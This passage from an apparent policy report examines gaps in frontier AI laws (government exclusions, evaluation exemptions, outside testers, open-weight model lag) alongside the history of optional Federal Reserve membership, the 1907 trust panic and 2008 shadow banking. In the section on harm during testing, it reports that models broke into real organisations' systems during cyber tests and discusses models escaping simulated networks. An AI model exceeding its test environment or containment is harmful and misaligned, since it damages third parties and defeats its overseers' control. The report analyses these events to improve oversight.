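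The American exclusions mostly concern government. Illinois defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer under its law. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A developer could therefore have fewer duties when it supplies the military than when it supplies commercial customers, and the public would have trouble finding out because the contract may be secret.

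New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities shared computing power. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster notes. New York's exemption matters little for now, because few universities can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. Joint projects could change that. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua University as a co-developer of GLM-4.6, although training that model took only about 4.4 × 10^24 operations.

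### Harm during testing

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests meant to find out whether the models could do harm. One of the victims was Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

Many duties in frontier AI laws begin when a developer deploys a model. Under California's law, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and Illinois has almost the same exclusion. The exclusion is reasonable because developers would let fewer outsiders test their models if every test counted as a deployment. But as a result, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report before a test in which a model tries to attack computers.

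The incident rules do apply before release, and California's report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But the Act defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that a break-in costing the victim $10 million and injuring nobody would probably go unreported, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

Developers also hire outside companies, such as the security firm Irregular, to test models' hacking abilities. A tester may build the simulated network, decide whether it has any connection to the internet, and watch the model while it runs. Mistakes in this work can let a model escape the simulated network. Because the tester hasn't trained a model, it is not a frontier developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and it doesn't clearly fit the EU's definition of a general-purpose model provider.

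For now, the frontier laws affect testers mainly through their clients. A large developer in California must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it can be fined for breaking that framework. If the developer has committed to running dangerous tests on isolated machines, a contractor's careless setup could put it in breach, but there may be no breach if the framework doesn't mention isolation. Ordinary law on negligence and computer crime still applies to both the developer and the contractor, but it takes effect after the damage is done and gives officials no reason to inspect the test beforehand.

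The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect a developer's employees who work on safety incidents, but the definition of those employees doesn't mention contractors' staff. Someone at a testing company who notices that a client's model repeatedly escapes containment may have less protection than the client's own engineers.

### How far behind are the open models?

How much the Chinese open-weight developers matter depends mostly on how close their models are to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference on the Capabilities Index was 8 points.

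The lag measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2.

A gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in months or points. An 8-point difference is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to close it. The uncertainty is also large, with ranges of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

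Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the factor of two applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearer eight months than four. Test results could also overstate the gap, because researchers often test Chinese models through outside hosts, which may run them badly.

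AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared cyber abilities more directly. It ran GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, on the same tests as earlier closed models and looked for the closest match. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that require a long series of steps, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI's previous internal evaluations had found a gap of six to ten months.

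The longer figure is probably the better guide to serious attacks, since a real intrusion resembles a range more than a single exercise. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

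| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, before 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber ranges | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

All these estimates describe past lags. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. Open models might reach the new level in about seven months, or they might take much longer. The estimates also measure the lag from the closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months by then.

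Even seven months is a short time for a hospital to replace vulnerable software. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker's account, but with open weights, nobody controls access, and the safeguards are easy to bypass, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes. An ability that was available only under supervision in February may therefore be available without it by the end of the summer, from a developer with no frontier duties in America.

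### The case for leaving most of them out

Many people think the exclusions are largely right. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls needless coverage a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She also worries about dangerous models that escape coverage, but wants the rules to stay focused on a small number of models. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. ARI supports much stricter rules, but would also limit the rules to a handful of well-resourced developers because the most salient risks are concentrated there.

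An attacker who wants an open model will download the best one available, so the fiftieth-best adds almost no danger. Regulating its developer would cost money and protect almost nobody. The same is true of most university projects and most companies that adapt a model to their own business.

Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the 2026 attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since most hospitals lack engineers as good as Hugging Face's.

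The case for exclusion is much weaker for the developer of the *best* open model. That model matters most to an attacker, and it may be only a few months behind systems whose developers must publish safety frameworks. In 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai have been among the companies in this position. Covering them would burden very few firms, but it would achieve little without a way to enforce the rules before they publish the weights.

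The case for exclusion is also weak for a laboratory with billions of dollars and no sales. It doesn't need the protection from compliance costs that a small company might, and if it doesn't release its models, outside researchers don't benefit from its exemption. Such a laboratory may pose no danger, but under current American rules the public would have to rely on the laboratory's own assurances.

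## What happened when American banks could choose whether to join the Federal Reserve?

Developers fall outside the frontier AI laws mostly because of where legislators drew the line. From 1913 to 1980, by contrast, many American banks could join or leave the Federal Reserve System, the country's central bank, as they liked. Members had to hold costly reserves and accept federal supervision, and most banks with a state charter stayed out. Congress eventually stopped trying to persuade them to join and required all banks to hold reserves, the most expensive duty of membership.

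### An optional central bank

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required national banks, which have federal charters, to join the new system but let state-chartered banks choose. *Liquidity Risk, Bank Networks, and the Value of Joining the Federal Reserve* (Calomiris, Jaremski and colleagues, 2015) explains that the system's founders had hoped every commercial bank would join but had to give way to long-standing political coalitions. Even a national bank could leave by switching to a state charter.

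A member bank could borrow from its regional Reserve Bank at the "discount window", using its loans as collateral, when depositors withdrew cash or local farmers needed credit. The Reserve Bank also provided members with payment services, such as cheque clearing, currency deliveries and, later, wire transfers.

In return, a member bank had to keep part of its deposits as reserves, which it could not lend. *A Historical Assessment of the Rationales and Functions of Reserve Requirements* (Goodfriend and Hargraves, 1983) gives the original ratios for deposits that customers could withdraw on demand: 18 per cent for banks in the main financial centres, 15 per cent in other large cities and 12 per cent elsewhere. The ratio for time deposits was 5 per cent. Balances at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) earned no interest, whereas a large commercial bank typically paid about 2 per cent on another bank's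 deposits. A member also had to buy stock in its Reserve Bank, meet a minimum level of capital, and stop charging fees for clearing cheques.

Only 37 state banks had joined the Federal Reserve by the end of 1916. By 1920 it had 1,486 state members, still a small minority of state banks. Less than 8 per cent of state banks joined in the first decade. Even counting national banks, the system included fewer than 40 per cent of the country's banks and less than 60 per cent of commercial bank assets.

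At first, state laws made it hard for some state banks to join. In 1914, only 20 states had laws that let their banks become members without substantial extra cost. Elsewhere, a bank might have had to meet federal and state reserve requirements separately, because the state didn't count money held at the Fed. State bankers also distrusted John Skelton Williams, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official who could examine their banks if they joined.

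In 1917, Congress made membership more attractive. It lowered the reserve ratios and let state members choose examination by state regulators, keep most of their charter powers, and leave the system if they wished. Charles Sabin, the president of Guaranty Trust in New York and a prominent opponent of joining, cited these changes when his company applied. State membership reached 938 by the end of 1918, partly because of the amendment and partly because more states were changing their own laws.

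The Fed therefore gained members partly by requiring less of them. Congress had similarly made national charters more attractive in 1864 by cutting the reserve ratio for most national banks outside the big cities from 25 to 15 per cent.

### Benefits without membership

A nonmember could get some of the Fed's benefits through a correspondent, a larger bank that holds deposits for smaller ones and provides them with services. If the correspondent was a member, it could borrow at the discount window and lend to the nonmember. The Fed tried to limit this by charging fees and forbidding members to use nonmembers' paper as collateral, but a correspondent could still borrow against its own loans and lend the proceeds to nonmembers. Correspondents urged their customers not to join, since a bank that dealt directly with the Fed would need them less.

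Calomiris and colleagues studied 267 state banks and trust companies in New York, 81 of which had joined the Federal Reserve by 1924. Large banks that held other banks' deposits were among the first to join, because access to the Fed helped them attract more of these deposits. Banks whose lending rose and fell sharply with the seasons tended to join later. Small banks with steadier lending, and those close to existing members, were less likely to join at all.

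Indirect access was not as good as membership. Lending grew more at member banks than at nonmembers, although some of the difference may be because banks with more demand for loans had more reason to join. Most state banks evidently still found indirect access good enough.

The Fed did impose one duty on nonmembers. It wanted all banks to pay cheques at face value, without deducting a fee. When some refused, it held their cheques for several months and threatened to send an agent to present them all at the counter for immediate payment in cash. New York's nonmembers gave in by early 1917, and others soon followed. The Fed didn't need to make these banks members because it could make refusing more expensive than complying.

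### Failures in the Depression

The reference article *Banking 1929-1941* gives the number of banks that suspended business each year because of financial difficulties. Some later reopened.

| Year | National banks | State members | Nonmembers | Nonmembers' share of suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 64 | 17 | 547 | 87% |
| 1930 | 161 | 27 | 1,104 | 85% |
| 1931 | 409 | 107 | 1,697 | 77% |
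| 1932 | 276 | 55 | 1,085 | 77% |
| 1933 | 1,101 | 174 | 2,616 | 67% |

Nonmembers accounted for 74 per cent of bank suspensions from 1930 to 1933. They had made up a little over 60 per cent of all banks in the mid-1920s, so they failed more often than members, but the difference is smaller than the 74 per cent figure alone suggests. The difference also doesn't show that membership would have saved them, because many nonmembers were small rural banks and the Fed's capital rules had kept some of the weakest banks from joining.

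The regulatory perimeter gave Fed officials a reason to pay less attention to banks outside it. According to a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), officials were less concerned about the bank failures of 1930 than they might have been because most of the failed banks were nonmembers, for which they "felt no responsibility".

But the nonmembers' troubles also affected members. Nonmembers kept much of their cash with larger correspondent banks and withdrew it when frightened depositors wanted their money. Calomiris and colleagues cite research finding that these withdrawals worsened the Depression's cash shortages, but they doubt that universal membership and a more active Fed would have been enough to prevent the waves of bank failures.

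### The attempt to make deposit insurance a condition

In 1933, Congress created the FDIC to insure bank deposits, and it nearly used this attractive benefit to end optional Fed membership. The Senate's bill required banks to join the Fed to get insurance, while the House's bill did not. House negotiators reluctantly accepted the Senate's version, and President Roosevelt signed the Banking Act on 16 June.

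The membership condition never took effect. Solvent state banks could join a temporary insurance fund from January 1934 without joining the Fed. Congress then postponed the deadline, limited the condition in 1935 to banks with at least $1 million in deposits, and repealed it in 1939.

If Fed membership had remained a condition of deposit insurance, most state banks would probably have joined, since few would have wanted to tell depositors that their savings were uninsured. Instead, a state bank could be insured without meeting the Fed's reserve requirements. It still came under federal supervision, because the 1933 Act gave the FDIC authority over state nonmember banks, according to the FDIC's timeline *The 1930's*.

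### What membership cost

A bank with $100 million of deposits and a 12 per cent reserve requirement must keep $12 million idle. If it could otherwise earn 9 per cent on that money, it gives up $1.08 million a year.

The actual cost of membership is lower, because the bank's state would also require reserves. Suppose that even as a nonmember, the bank would keep $8 million in balances that earn no interest. Membership then ties up only another $4 million, which costs the bank $360,000 a year at 9 per cent.

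The bank also receives services. Gilbert (1977), in *Utilization of Federal Reserve Bank Services by Member Banks*, surveyed 233 members served by the St Louis Fed. For banks of roughly this size, the services they used each year cost the Reserve Bank about 1 per cent of their reserve balances. On $12 million, that is $120,000. If the services are worth what they cost to provide, the bank's net cost is $240,000 a year:

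net cost = (interest rate × extra idle reserves) − value of services

| Interest rate | Interest lost on the extra $4 million | Value of services | Net cost of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80,000 | $120,000 | −$40,000 (a gain) |
| 3% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| 9% | $360,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |

A bank whose duties stayed the same would want to be a member when interest rates were 2 per cent but would have a good reason to leave when they were 9 per cent. Banks roughly followed this pattern as inflation pushed up rates from the late 1960s.

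The example simplifies the rules by applying one ratio to all deposits. Fed staff estimated that the actual burden in 1977 was more than $650 million for all members, or about 9 per cent of their pre-tax profits (Fed chairman G. William Miller, *Proposals on Financial Institution Reserve Requirements and Related Issues*, 1978). For banks with less than $10 million in deposits, the burden was over 20 per cent of pre-tax profits.

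States were more generous than the Fed about what counted as reserves, though their required ratios were not generally lower. In most states, a nonmember could count deposits with a correspondent bank, which gave it services in return. It could also count cheques it had deposited but not yet collected. Gilbert calculated that uncollected cheques at 49 members around St Louis equalled 82.6 per cent of their reserve balances. About half the states let nonmembers hold some of their reserves in government securities that paid interest. Enforcement was also weaker, and 30 states had no fixed fine for holding too little in reserve.

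Small members often paid for services they barely used. Of the 100 smallest banks in Gilbert's survey, only 16 settled cheques through their own accounts at the Fed. The others used a correspondent bank and usually had to keep a balance with it as well. The 12 largest banks deposited 79 per cent of all the cheques. This helps explain why very large banks stayed, even though the Fed's reserve ratios were higher for them. They also had more ways to raise money that carried little or no reserve requirement.

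### Members leave

The Fed's share of banks and deposits fell for three decades after the Second World War.

| Date | Members' share of banks | Members' share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 49.1% | 86.3% |
| 1960 | 46% | – |
| End of 1976 | 39.3% | 73.8% |
| End of 1977 | Under 40% | Under 73% |

The figures for 1945 and 1976 are from Gilbert, and those for 1977 are from Miller. *The Cost of Membership in the Federal Reserve System* (Varvel, 1977) gives the figure for 1960 and also reports that a large majority of new banks were choosing not to join. The decline therefore came both from members leaving and from new banks staying out, so a count of departures alone would understate it.

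In the eight years before Miller's testimony in July 1978, 430 banks left the Federal Reserve and only 103 joined. Sixty-nine left in 1977, including a record 15 with deposits above $100 million. Most of the banks that left were small, but most member banks were small too.

The decline was fastest in New England, where savings institutions had begun to offer NOW accounts, which worked like current accounts but paid interest. Competition for deposits made banks more aware of how much of their money earned no interest. Members' share of the region's deposits fell from 73 per cent to less than 62 per cent in three years.

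A banker thinking of leaving the Federal Reserve in 1980 asked a New York Fed official what his bank would lose. The official told him that a correspondent bank could do most of what the Fed did but could not lend at the discount window. The bank then arranged credit lines with several correspondents to replace that lending too. *Who Opened Federal Reserve Accounts After the 1980 Monetary Control Act?* (DeCarlo and Rose, 2026) retells the story from a contemporary account.

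The threat of departure also limited what the Fed could ask of the banks that stayed. Miller told Congress that the Fed had made little use of changes in reserve ratios, partly because raising them might drive out more members. A regulator whose firms can leave can lose influence even over those that stay.

It is less clear how much harm the departures did. Miller warned that the Fed was losing control of the money supply and that fewer banks could readily borrow from it in a crisis. Goodfriend and Hargraves, who worked at the Richmond Fed, argue that reserve requirements had never served such purposes well and had mainly helped to finance the government, because the Fed passes its profits to the Treasury. On Miller's figures, withdrawals since 1970 cost the Treasury about $100 million in 1977. This loss is easier to demonstrate than the loss of monetary control.

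### The Monetary Control Act of 1980

The Fed originally planned to make membership cheaper by paying interest on reserves. In 1978, it sent Congress a broader package that would also apply reserve requirements to nonmembers. Congress left out the interest payments because it thought universal requirements would be enough to stop banks from leaving.

The Monetary Control Act of 1980 applied the Fed's reserve requirements to all depository institutions, including credit unions and thrifts (savings banks and savings and loan associations). It also lowered and simplified the requirements and gave nonmembers an eight-year transition. In return, nonmembers gained access to the discount window and the Fed's payment services, and the Fed began charging everyone for the payment services. It would have been hard to justify requiring reserves from nonmembers while giving free services only to members.

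State banks could still decline to join, but leaving no longer freed them from the Fed's reserve requirements, so the main reason to leave was gone. The Act left nonmembers with their existing supervisors and extended the regulatory perimeter only for reserve requirements.

*A Brief History of the U.S. Regulatory Perimeter* (Tabor, Di Lucido and Zhang, 2021) shows that when American banks face competition from outside the perimeter, they often seek lighter rules or change their charters, and Congress eventually extends the perimeter. A crisis or scandal often prompts Congress to act, but in 1980 the Federal Reserve's steady loss of members was enough.

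Roughly 5,400 members already had an account at the Fed, and about 35,000 other institutions could now open one. DeCarlo and Rose of the Chicago Fed estimate from its administrative records that by 1992 only 53 per cent of nonmember banks, 48 per cent of thrifts and 7 per cent of credit unions had done so. Whether an institution opened an account depended heavily on its size.

| Assets | Nonmember banks with an account, 1992 | Thrifts | Credit unions |
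|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 million | 35.6% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| $50–300 million | 70.4% | 37.4% | 51.1% |
| Over $300 million | 91.2% | 81.1% | 78.7% |

Former members were also more likely to open an account. By the end of 1983, 35 per cent of the banks that had left in the 1970s had one, compared with 18 per cent of other nonmembers. The former members had probably been content with the Fed's services and had left because of its reserve requirements. Among all nonmember banks, 32 per cent of those within 50 miles of a Fed facility had opened an account, compared with 14 per cent of those further away.

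Most small institutions kept using correspondents or, if they were credit unions, larger "corporate" credit unions that did the same job. Even the nonmember banks that opened accounts at the Fed typically kept far more money with correspondents. Thousands of institutions did not use Fed services directly when they could, though many people before 1980 had treated access to them as a valuable privilege of membership. If the Act had relied on the new services to attract nonmembers, it would have missed most of the small ones. Its reserve requirements applied whether or not an institution opened an account.

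### What carries over to AI

When firms can choose whether to be covered, they tend to leave as the burden of membership grows, unless membership gives them something they can't get outside. The burden can grow even if the rules stay the same, as it did for banks when interest rates rose. For an AI developer in a voluntary safety scheme, it could grow when competition intensifies, because a month's delay for testing then gives rivals a greater advantage.

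The benefit of joining also has to be hard for members to pass on to non-members. Today, banks use a "master account" at the Fed to send payments and get emergency loans, and Judge and Menand, in *Regionalism and the Federal Reserve Banks*, call access to one "often existential". This is probably true for a cryptocurrency bank that correspondent banks are reluctant to serve, but DeCarlo and Rose's figures show that many ordinary institutions manage without one. An AI safety scheme could have the same weakness as Fed membership if its main benefits are published research and greater public trust in the industry, because developers that stay out would get much of the benefit too.

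The history of Fed membership is more relevant to voluntary AI safety schemes than to the frontier AI laws already in force, which are mandatory. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations can't opt out of California's law, although it can plan its next model to stay below the threshold, much as a national bank could change its charter to leave the Fed. Even in voluntary schemes, AI companies' reasons for joining or refusing may be quite different from a bank's.

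A bank that left the Fed remained under state supervision and, if it had deposit insurance, under the FDIC's, whereas an AI developer outside the frontier laws may have no safety supervisor. Partial coverage is also more dangerous in AI. The Fed wanted to influence the total amount of money and credit, and with 72 per cent of deposits in member banks it still had considerable power to do so. But a safety scheme that covered 72 per cent of AI developers could fail because of a single developer outside it.

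Keeping AI developers in a scheme should be easier in one respect than keeping banks in the Federal Reserve. A bank gained almost nothing from holding more reserves than its own business needed. But an AI developer has its own reasons to protect its weights and test its models, so a scheme that requires both may add much less to its costs than its total safety spending suggests.

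## What happened when financial risk grew outside the supervised banks?

A bank that left the Federal Reserve still had a state supervisor. Firms that start to do a bank's work without being banks are a harder problem. Such firms had grown very large by 1907 and again by 2008, and the panics of both years centred on them.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart called this the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argues that a rule that really constrains the firms it covers puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside its scope, so business moves to the firms outside.

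*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart co-wrote after the crash, argues that an effective rule usually lowers a firm's profits because it stops the firm from doing what it would prefer to do. Unregulated firms can then offer customers better terms, and regulated firms open unregulated businesses of their own to share in the higher returns. A crisis usually hits the unprotected firms first. Their creditors move their money somewhere safer, so these firms have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the crisis worse.

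The report finds no easy remedy. A government could stop banks from lending to unregulated firms, but foreign banks might lend instead, or hedge funds might jointly set up an institution to provide banking services. The government could instead protect only "narrow banks", which hold nothing but safe assets. Because these banks would earn little and pay depositors little, most business would go elsewhere, and voters with money there would demand protection too. Regulating every financial firm alike, or none, would remove most of the problem, but the report considers both unrealistic.

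Goodhart and his co-authors accept that regulation sometimes raises profits, because customers trust a regulated product more or because the rules keep competitors out. They also suggest that if firms aren't trying to avoid a rule, it may not be working. This is useful advice for a supervisor, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a lack of avoidance can always be treated as evidence of a weak rule.

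### New York's trust companies

Trust companies began by looking after estates and other property for clients. By 1907, those in New York also took deposits that customers could withdraw in cash on demand. Tallman and Moen attribute the rapid growth of these deposits mainly to restrictions on national banks. For example, the trusts' state charters let them invest directly in shares and real estate, which national banks could not do.

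The trusts also held much less cash than national banks. Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* puts the trusts' reserves at around 5 per cent of deposits, compared with 25 per cent for national banks. If each took in $100 of deposits and lent out everything it didn't hold as cash at 5 per cent annual interest, the trust would earn $4.75 a year and the national bank $3.75.

| | National bank | Trust company |
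|---|---|---|
| Cash | $25 | $5 |
| Loans | $75 | $95 |
| Interest earned in a year | $3.75 | $4.75 |
| Cash left if depositors withdraw $10 | $15 | None, and $5 still to find |

The trust earns an extra dollar a year, which it can use to attract depositors, but it runs out of cash much sooner. The actual difference in interest paid to depositors was larger. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) reports that trusts paid 2 to 5 per cent at the turn of the century, while banks paid individual depositors nothing. Low reserves were therefore probably only part of the trusts' advantage.

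Tallman (2012), in *The Panic of 1907*, estimates that trusts held nearly a third of New York City's deposits. The banks also depended on trusts to make short loans to stockbrokers. National banks couldn't lend without collateral, and a broker couldn't offer shares as collateral until he had bought them. In the morning, a trust lent him the money to buy the shares, and by the end of the day he repaid it with a loan from a national bank.

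The New York Clearing House, a private association of banks, settled cheques between its members and lent to them in emergencies. Trusts were not members, but some used it through member banks. In 1903, it told these trusts to hold cash worth at least 5 per cent of their deposits, and it planned to raise this minimum in stages. That is consistent with Tallman, who describes the terms as an offer of membership and gives the requirement as 10 per cent, less than half of what member national banks had to hold.

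Nine of the 26 trusts that used the Clearing House withdrew, and 17 initially accepted the new terms. The nine had $251 million of deposits and the 17 had $146 million, so the trusts that left had, on average, more than three times the deposits of those that stayed. By June 1904, all but two of the trusts in Manhattan had stopped using the Clearing House. The trusts that left reportedly increased their reserves greatly anyway, so some of them may have objected more to the Clearing House's authority than to holding more cash.

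### The run on Knickerbocker Trust

Knickerbocker Trust was one of the two Manhattan trust companies that kept using the Clearing House, so its trouble did not come from leaving. But it was not a member and had no right to emergency loans.

On 16 October 1907, two speculators, Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks linked to the two men. The Clearing House examined those that were members, declared them solvent, lent them money and forced Heinze and Morse out, which calmed the depositors.

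Two days after the failed corner, news broke that Knickerbocker's president, Charles Barney, was an associate of Morse. A run began, and the National Bank of Commerce, which cleared Knickerbocker's cheques, lent the trust money to pay depositors. On 21 October, the National Bank of Commerce asked the Clearing House to help, but the Clearing House refused because it was keeping its resources for members. The financier J. P. Morgan also refused, because his examiner couldn't tell in time whether Knickerbocker was solvent. The National Bank of Commerce then announced that it would stop clearing for the trust. The next day, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million, Knickerbocker closed.

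Knickerbocker held only 2.3 per cent of the city's deposits, but its closure frightened depositors at other trusts. The interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers rose from 9.5 to 70 per cent that day and reached 100 per cent two days later. *Outside Lending in the NYC Call Loan Market* (Moen and Tallman, 2014) explains that the large New York banks had kept this market supplied with funds in earlier panics, but lending by trusts and by banks outside the city had since weakened the large New York banks' influence over it.

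Morgan and the Clearing House banks soon changed course and helped the next trust in trouble. Even so, New York's trusts lost over 36 per cent of their deposits between late August and mid-December, while deposits at the city's national banks rose. In the $100 example, a trust that lost $36 of deposits would have had to call in or sell about a third of its loans.

American industrial output fell 17 per cent in 1908. *Economic Effects of Runs on Early 'Shadow Banks'* (Frydman, Hilt and Zhou, 2012) traced part of the damage to companies affiliated with the worst-hit trusts. These companies cut investment by nearly half, and their ties to the trusts accounted for at least 18.4 per cent of the national fall in corporate investment that year.

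The events of 1907 fit Goodhart's account well, including the movement of deposits to the better-protected banks. But the panic also reached those banks. Banks elsewhere in the country withdrew unusually large sums from New York's national banks, and the Clearing House banks restricted cash withdrawals.

It is less clear whether looser rules or the lack of emergency loans did the damage to New York's trusts. In Chicago, trusts belonged to the local clearing house and could draw on its reserves. Moen and Tallman (1995), in *Clearinghouse Access and Bank Runs*, find that Chicago's trusts suffered no large-scale runs and argue that access to reserves made the difference. If so, a promise of emergency loans might have protected New York's trusts even without stricter rules. But the comparison covers only two cities, and the scandal was in New York. Frydman and Hilt, in *The Panic of 1907*, conclude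 that the runs happened partly because depositors mistakenly believed their own trusts were involved in the scandal.

### Bank-like business in 2008

A century later, a large part of American finance, known as shadow banking, again relied on short-term borrowing without bank supervision. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, said in June 2008 that the five large investment banks had held about $4 trillion of assets in early 2007, compared with about $10 trillion for the entire banking system.

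Investment banks raised much of their money through repurchase agreements, or "repos". A bank might sell a lender $102 of securities for $100 and agree to buy them back the next day for slightly more than $100. A repo resembles a deposit because the lender can take its money back almost at once by declining to renew. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, had about $33 of assets for every dollar of its owners' money at the end of 2007. A 3 per cent fall in the value of those assets would have left it nearly insolvent.

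Many of the lenders were money market funds, which pooled investors' cash, bought short-term debt and let investors withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share. The funds looked to savers like bank accounts that paid more interest, but they had no deposit insurance and held no capital against losses.

The insurance group AIG did another part of a bank's work by taking on the risk that borrowers would default. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a debt goes bad, on more than $500 billion of debt. Because these contracts were not legally insurance, AIG did not have to hold an insurer's reserves against them. When the debts fell in value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, it owed billions of dollars in collateral that it could not raise.

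| Firm | Assets before its failure or rescue | Main overseer | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | $395 billion | SEC, through a voluntary programme | JPMorgan Chase bought it in March with help from the Federal Reserve |
| Lehman Brothers | $639 billion | SEC, through the same programme | Went bankrupt on 15 September |
| Reserve Primary Fund | $62 billion | SEC, under the rules for investment funds | Its shares fell below $1 on 16 September |
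| AIG | About $1 trillion | State insurance regulators, and a federal thrift regulator for the group | The Federal Reserve agreed on 16 September to lend it up to $85 billion |

The Reserve Primary Fund had put only a little over 1 per cent of its money into Lehman's debt. When it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week, and many moved to funds that held only government debt. The Treasury then guaranteed money market funds, the kind of rescue Goodhart and his co-authors expect once enough voters have money outside the supervised banks.

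AIG lost $99 billion in 2008. Government support for it reached about $182 billion, though the government eventually recovered more than it put in. Regulators did not designate AIG for Federal Reserve supervision until 2013. Moen and Tallman report that Lehman's customers waited nearly six years for their money. They compare Lehman with Knickerbocker because each was cut off from the lender that might have saved it.

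### The SEC's voluntary programme

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the parts of investment banks that traded securities for customers, but it had no general power over their parent companies. In 2004, it offered to supervise whole groups on a voluntary basis. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

The firms had two good reasons to volunteer for the SEC programme. The European Union would impose its own requirements on foreign financial groups operating there unless a supervisor oversaw the whole group. The programme also let a firm use its own risk models to calculate how much capital its trading business needed, which could lower the amount. In return, the parent company reported its capital, kept a pool of cash and easily sold assets, and let SEC staff examine its risk controls.

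Bear Stearns met the programme's capital standard until it collapsed. Its pool of cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days in March 2008, as lenders stopped renewing its loans. By late September, the programme had no firms left to supervise. Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to banks, Lehman was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve supervises.

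SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the voluntary supervision program on 26 September, saying the past six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed Congress for not giving any agency authority over these parent companies. He argued that letting firms leave at any time weakened the SEC's mandate and reduced its influence over the firms that stayed.

Cox was probably right that the freedom to leave weakened the SEC, but his explanation was also convenient for his agency. The SEC's inspector general reported the same week that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including heavy exposure to mortgages, and had not acted to limit the risk. The capital and liquidity standards also did not account for the possibility that lenders might refuse to lend even against good collateral. A compulsory programme with the same staff and standards could have failed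 in the same way.

### Failures inside the perimeter

Many closely supervised institutions failed too. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with insured deposits and about $307 billion of assets, became the largest bank failure in American history in September 2008. Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve supervised, needed $45 billion of government capital. In Britain, a regulated bank called Northern Rock that had offered mortgages for more than the value of the home suffered a run in 2007.

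Some of these losses began outside the perimeter and then reached the regulated banks. Banks had set up separate investment vehicles that borrowed for short periods to buy long-term debt. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* gives these vehicles as an example of regulated firms moving business outside the perimeter. When the vehicles' lenders stopped lending, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its own books. But many bad mortgages had been inside banks all along, so firms avoiding regulation can't explain the whole crisis.

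The earlier history is similarly mixed. Supervision did not guarantee that a bank was safe. Tallman notes that the panics before 1907 mainly hit national banks, and that only four of the 13 New York institutions that failed in 1907 were trusts. That count understates the trusts' importance, because Moen and Tallman (1992) found in *The Bank Panic of 1907* that New York's loans and deposits fell only at trusts.

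Business also moves outside the supervised banks for reasons unrelated to regulation. In the 1920s, large companies began to sell more shares and bonds and borrow less from banks. Di Lucido and her co-authors attribute part of the recent growth of financial technology companies to newer or better technology. Regulation can still determine who benefits from such a change. State banks and trusts could follow their customers into the securities business in the 1920s, while national banks mostly couldn't, and many gave up their national charters.

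### A line that Congress keeps redrawing

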